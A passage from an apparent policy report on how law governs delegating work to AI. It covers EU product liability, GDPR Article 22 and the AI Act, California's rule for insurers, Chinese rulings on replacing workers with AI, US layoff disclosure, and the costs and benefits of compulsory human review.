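The Directive changes little for the claims office, however. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim usually loses only money, which the Directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap for AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its agent causes. The Directive matters more for an AI that controls a home's heating, because an error could start a fire.

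Product liability law does not penalise premature automation as such. A product is not defective just because a better version comes out later. In most countries a manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help developers whose systems fail in unexpected ways.

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have the necessary laws in place by 9 December. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers who write for companies that face such claims, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had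 still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for now.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

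### Decisions that need a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 therefore often guarantees human review only to people who ask for it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that firms can use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

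In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what "solely" means. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making any decision while the bank claimed that a person had made it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority over the decision rather than formal authority.

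The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. An office that settles car insurance claims would mostly fall outside these duties even then.

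California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, they may not let an algorithm deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve care by itself, so the law requires human review where an error could leave a patient untreated.

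A reviewer who approves nearly everything does not necessarily break any of these rules. If an AI makes one error in a thousand cases, even a perfect reviewer will accept 999 of its answers. Reviewers should be judged by whether they would have noticed the wrong one.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would a reviewer who approves nearly everything be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | In force | Only if the reviewer really considers each case and can change the result |
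| AI Act oversight duty | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Perhaps, since the Act sets no minimum share of errors to catch |
| California insurer rule | In force | Only if a qualified professional considers the patient's own circumstances |

European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22, but a token review can be hard to tell from a real one. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A doctor had signed each refusal, so a regulator who checked only the signatures would have found nothing wrong. Records of the time spent on each case would reveal such extreme examples, and planting errors in some cases could identify reviewers who take longer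 but still miss mistakes.

### Dismissing workers whom AI replaces

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace an employee with AI. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a quality supervisor named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. After AI took over the work, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation.

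Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation, makes the contract impossible to perform. The company argued that replacing the worker with AI was such a change. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court disagreed. It also found the new post unreasonable because of the pay cut, and upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. The court published the case in April 2026 as an example for others.

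An arbitration panel in Beijing had ruled similarly for a worker named Liu, who had entered map data by hand since 2009. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the employer switched to AI data collection in 2024 and closed the department. The panel reasoned that because the company had chosen to adopt AI, it could not pass the risk of that choice to the worker.

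These rulings leave firms free to automate. Zhou's employer offered him a sum equal to about 12.5 months of his pay. The company would recover that sum in 16 months if the AI saved it 20,000 yuan a month, but would need 13 years if the AI saved only 2,000. Dismissal costs therefore discourage so-so automation far more than automation that saves a lot. But they don't apply when a firm leaves posts empty, as Klarna did, and they may make employers more reluctant to hire.

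In October 2026, China's central government issued guidelines that prioritise AI in dangerous work and in industries short of labour, and call for careful control of how fast it spreads in labour-intensive ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports that the guidelines also call for notice to workers before large deployments. It is too early to know whether employers will follow them.

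### Disclosing layoffs

US states have mostly asked employers for information. In 2025, New York began asking companies that file mass-layoff notices whether AI was a reason. According to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, the state's notice rules can apply to layoffs of as few as 25 people. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that no business gave AI as a reason in the first year.

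Yet Challenger counted tens of thousands of US job cuts that employers publicly blamed on AI in 2025. Perhaps few of those cuts were in New York, or the companies did not file notices there. Some firms may also blame AI when talking to investors but not when answering the state, in which case one account is misleading. The state would have to compare the notices with the companies' public statements to find out.

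Connecticut introduced a similar duty on 1 October 2026. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* explains that employers must disclose whether a layoff is related to AI "or another technological change", so an employer could answer "yes" because of an ordinary software upgrade.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. According to the National Law Review, it would require covered employers to report every year on how AI affects hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that the governor had not signed it as of early September. Information about tasks would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer on layoffs, because it could show which work firms gave to AI even when nobody lost a job. None of these rules makes a premature layoff more expensive for a firm, except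 by embarrassing it.

### Taxes on automation

Economists have proposed automation taxes to correct several of the distortions described earlier, but politicians have done little to introduce them. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a committee staff report recommending a "robot tax" on large corporations. The same month, Anthropic published policy ideas that included taxing computing power or the text that AI models generate. Neither was a bill, and no automation tax of the kind economists have modelled appears to be in force. The largest relevant tax change in this period, the US act of July 2025, favoured investment in machines.

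### What regulation can cost

Compulsory review costs the same per case however few errors the AI makes. In the claims office, a reviewer costs $2 a case and catches half of the errors, each of which does $250 of harm in total. Review is worth its cost to society only while the AI makes errors in more than 1.6% of cases. At an error rate of 0.1%, it prevents 12.5 cents of harm for every $2 spent. If the error rate falls, a law that requires a person to review every case may become wasteful within a few years, even if it was sensible when legislators passed it.

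Reviewers can also make decisions worse, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they had no way to check the AI's advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. Green also warns that the policies can make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame for errors onto reviewers. These findings support testing reviewers and banning some systems outright as much as they support requiring less review.

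Rules can also delay systems that would help. In the claims office, AI with a reviewer who catches half its errors saves society about $2.30 a claim compared with a person working alone. If new rules delayed this system by a year, society would lose about $23,000 on 10,000 claims. Banning AI would be better than letting the insurer use it without review, but worse than requiring review.

There is evidence that digital regulation can reduce the supply of new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that launches of new apps fell by half. They studied the law as a whole, so their results do not show the effect of Article 22 alone. Some of the lost apps may also have had little value or handled people's data carelessly.

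Broad rules are especially likely to burden harmless uses. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users about possible errors. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that would have covered artistic work and might have violated free-speech protections. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the bill. The warning would probably have done little to stop premature delegation, because it would not have depended on how often a system was wrong.

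A regulator could instead link the duty to review to the AI's measured error rate. In the claims office, the insurer could drop routine review once independent tests made it 95% likely that the rate was below 1.6%. This would require about 190 checked cases without an error, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to show a rate below 0.1%. The regulator would have to prevent the insurer from choosing easy cases for the test, and require a new test whenever the AI or the mix of claims changed.
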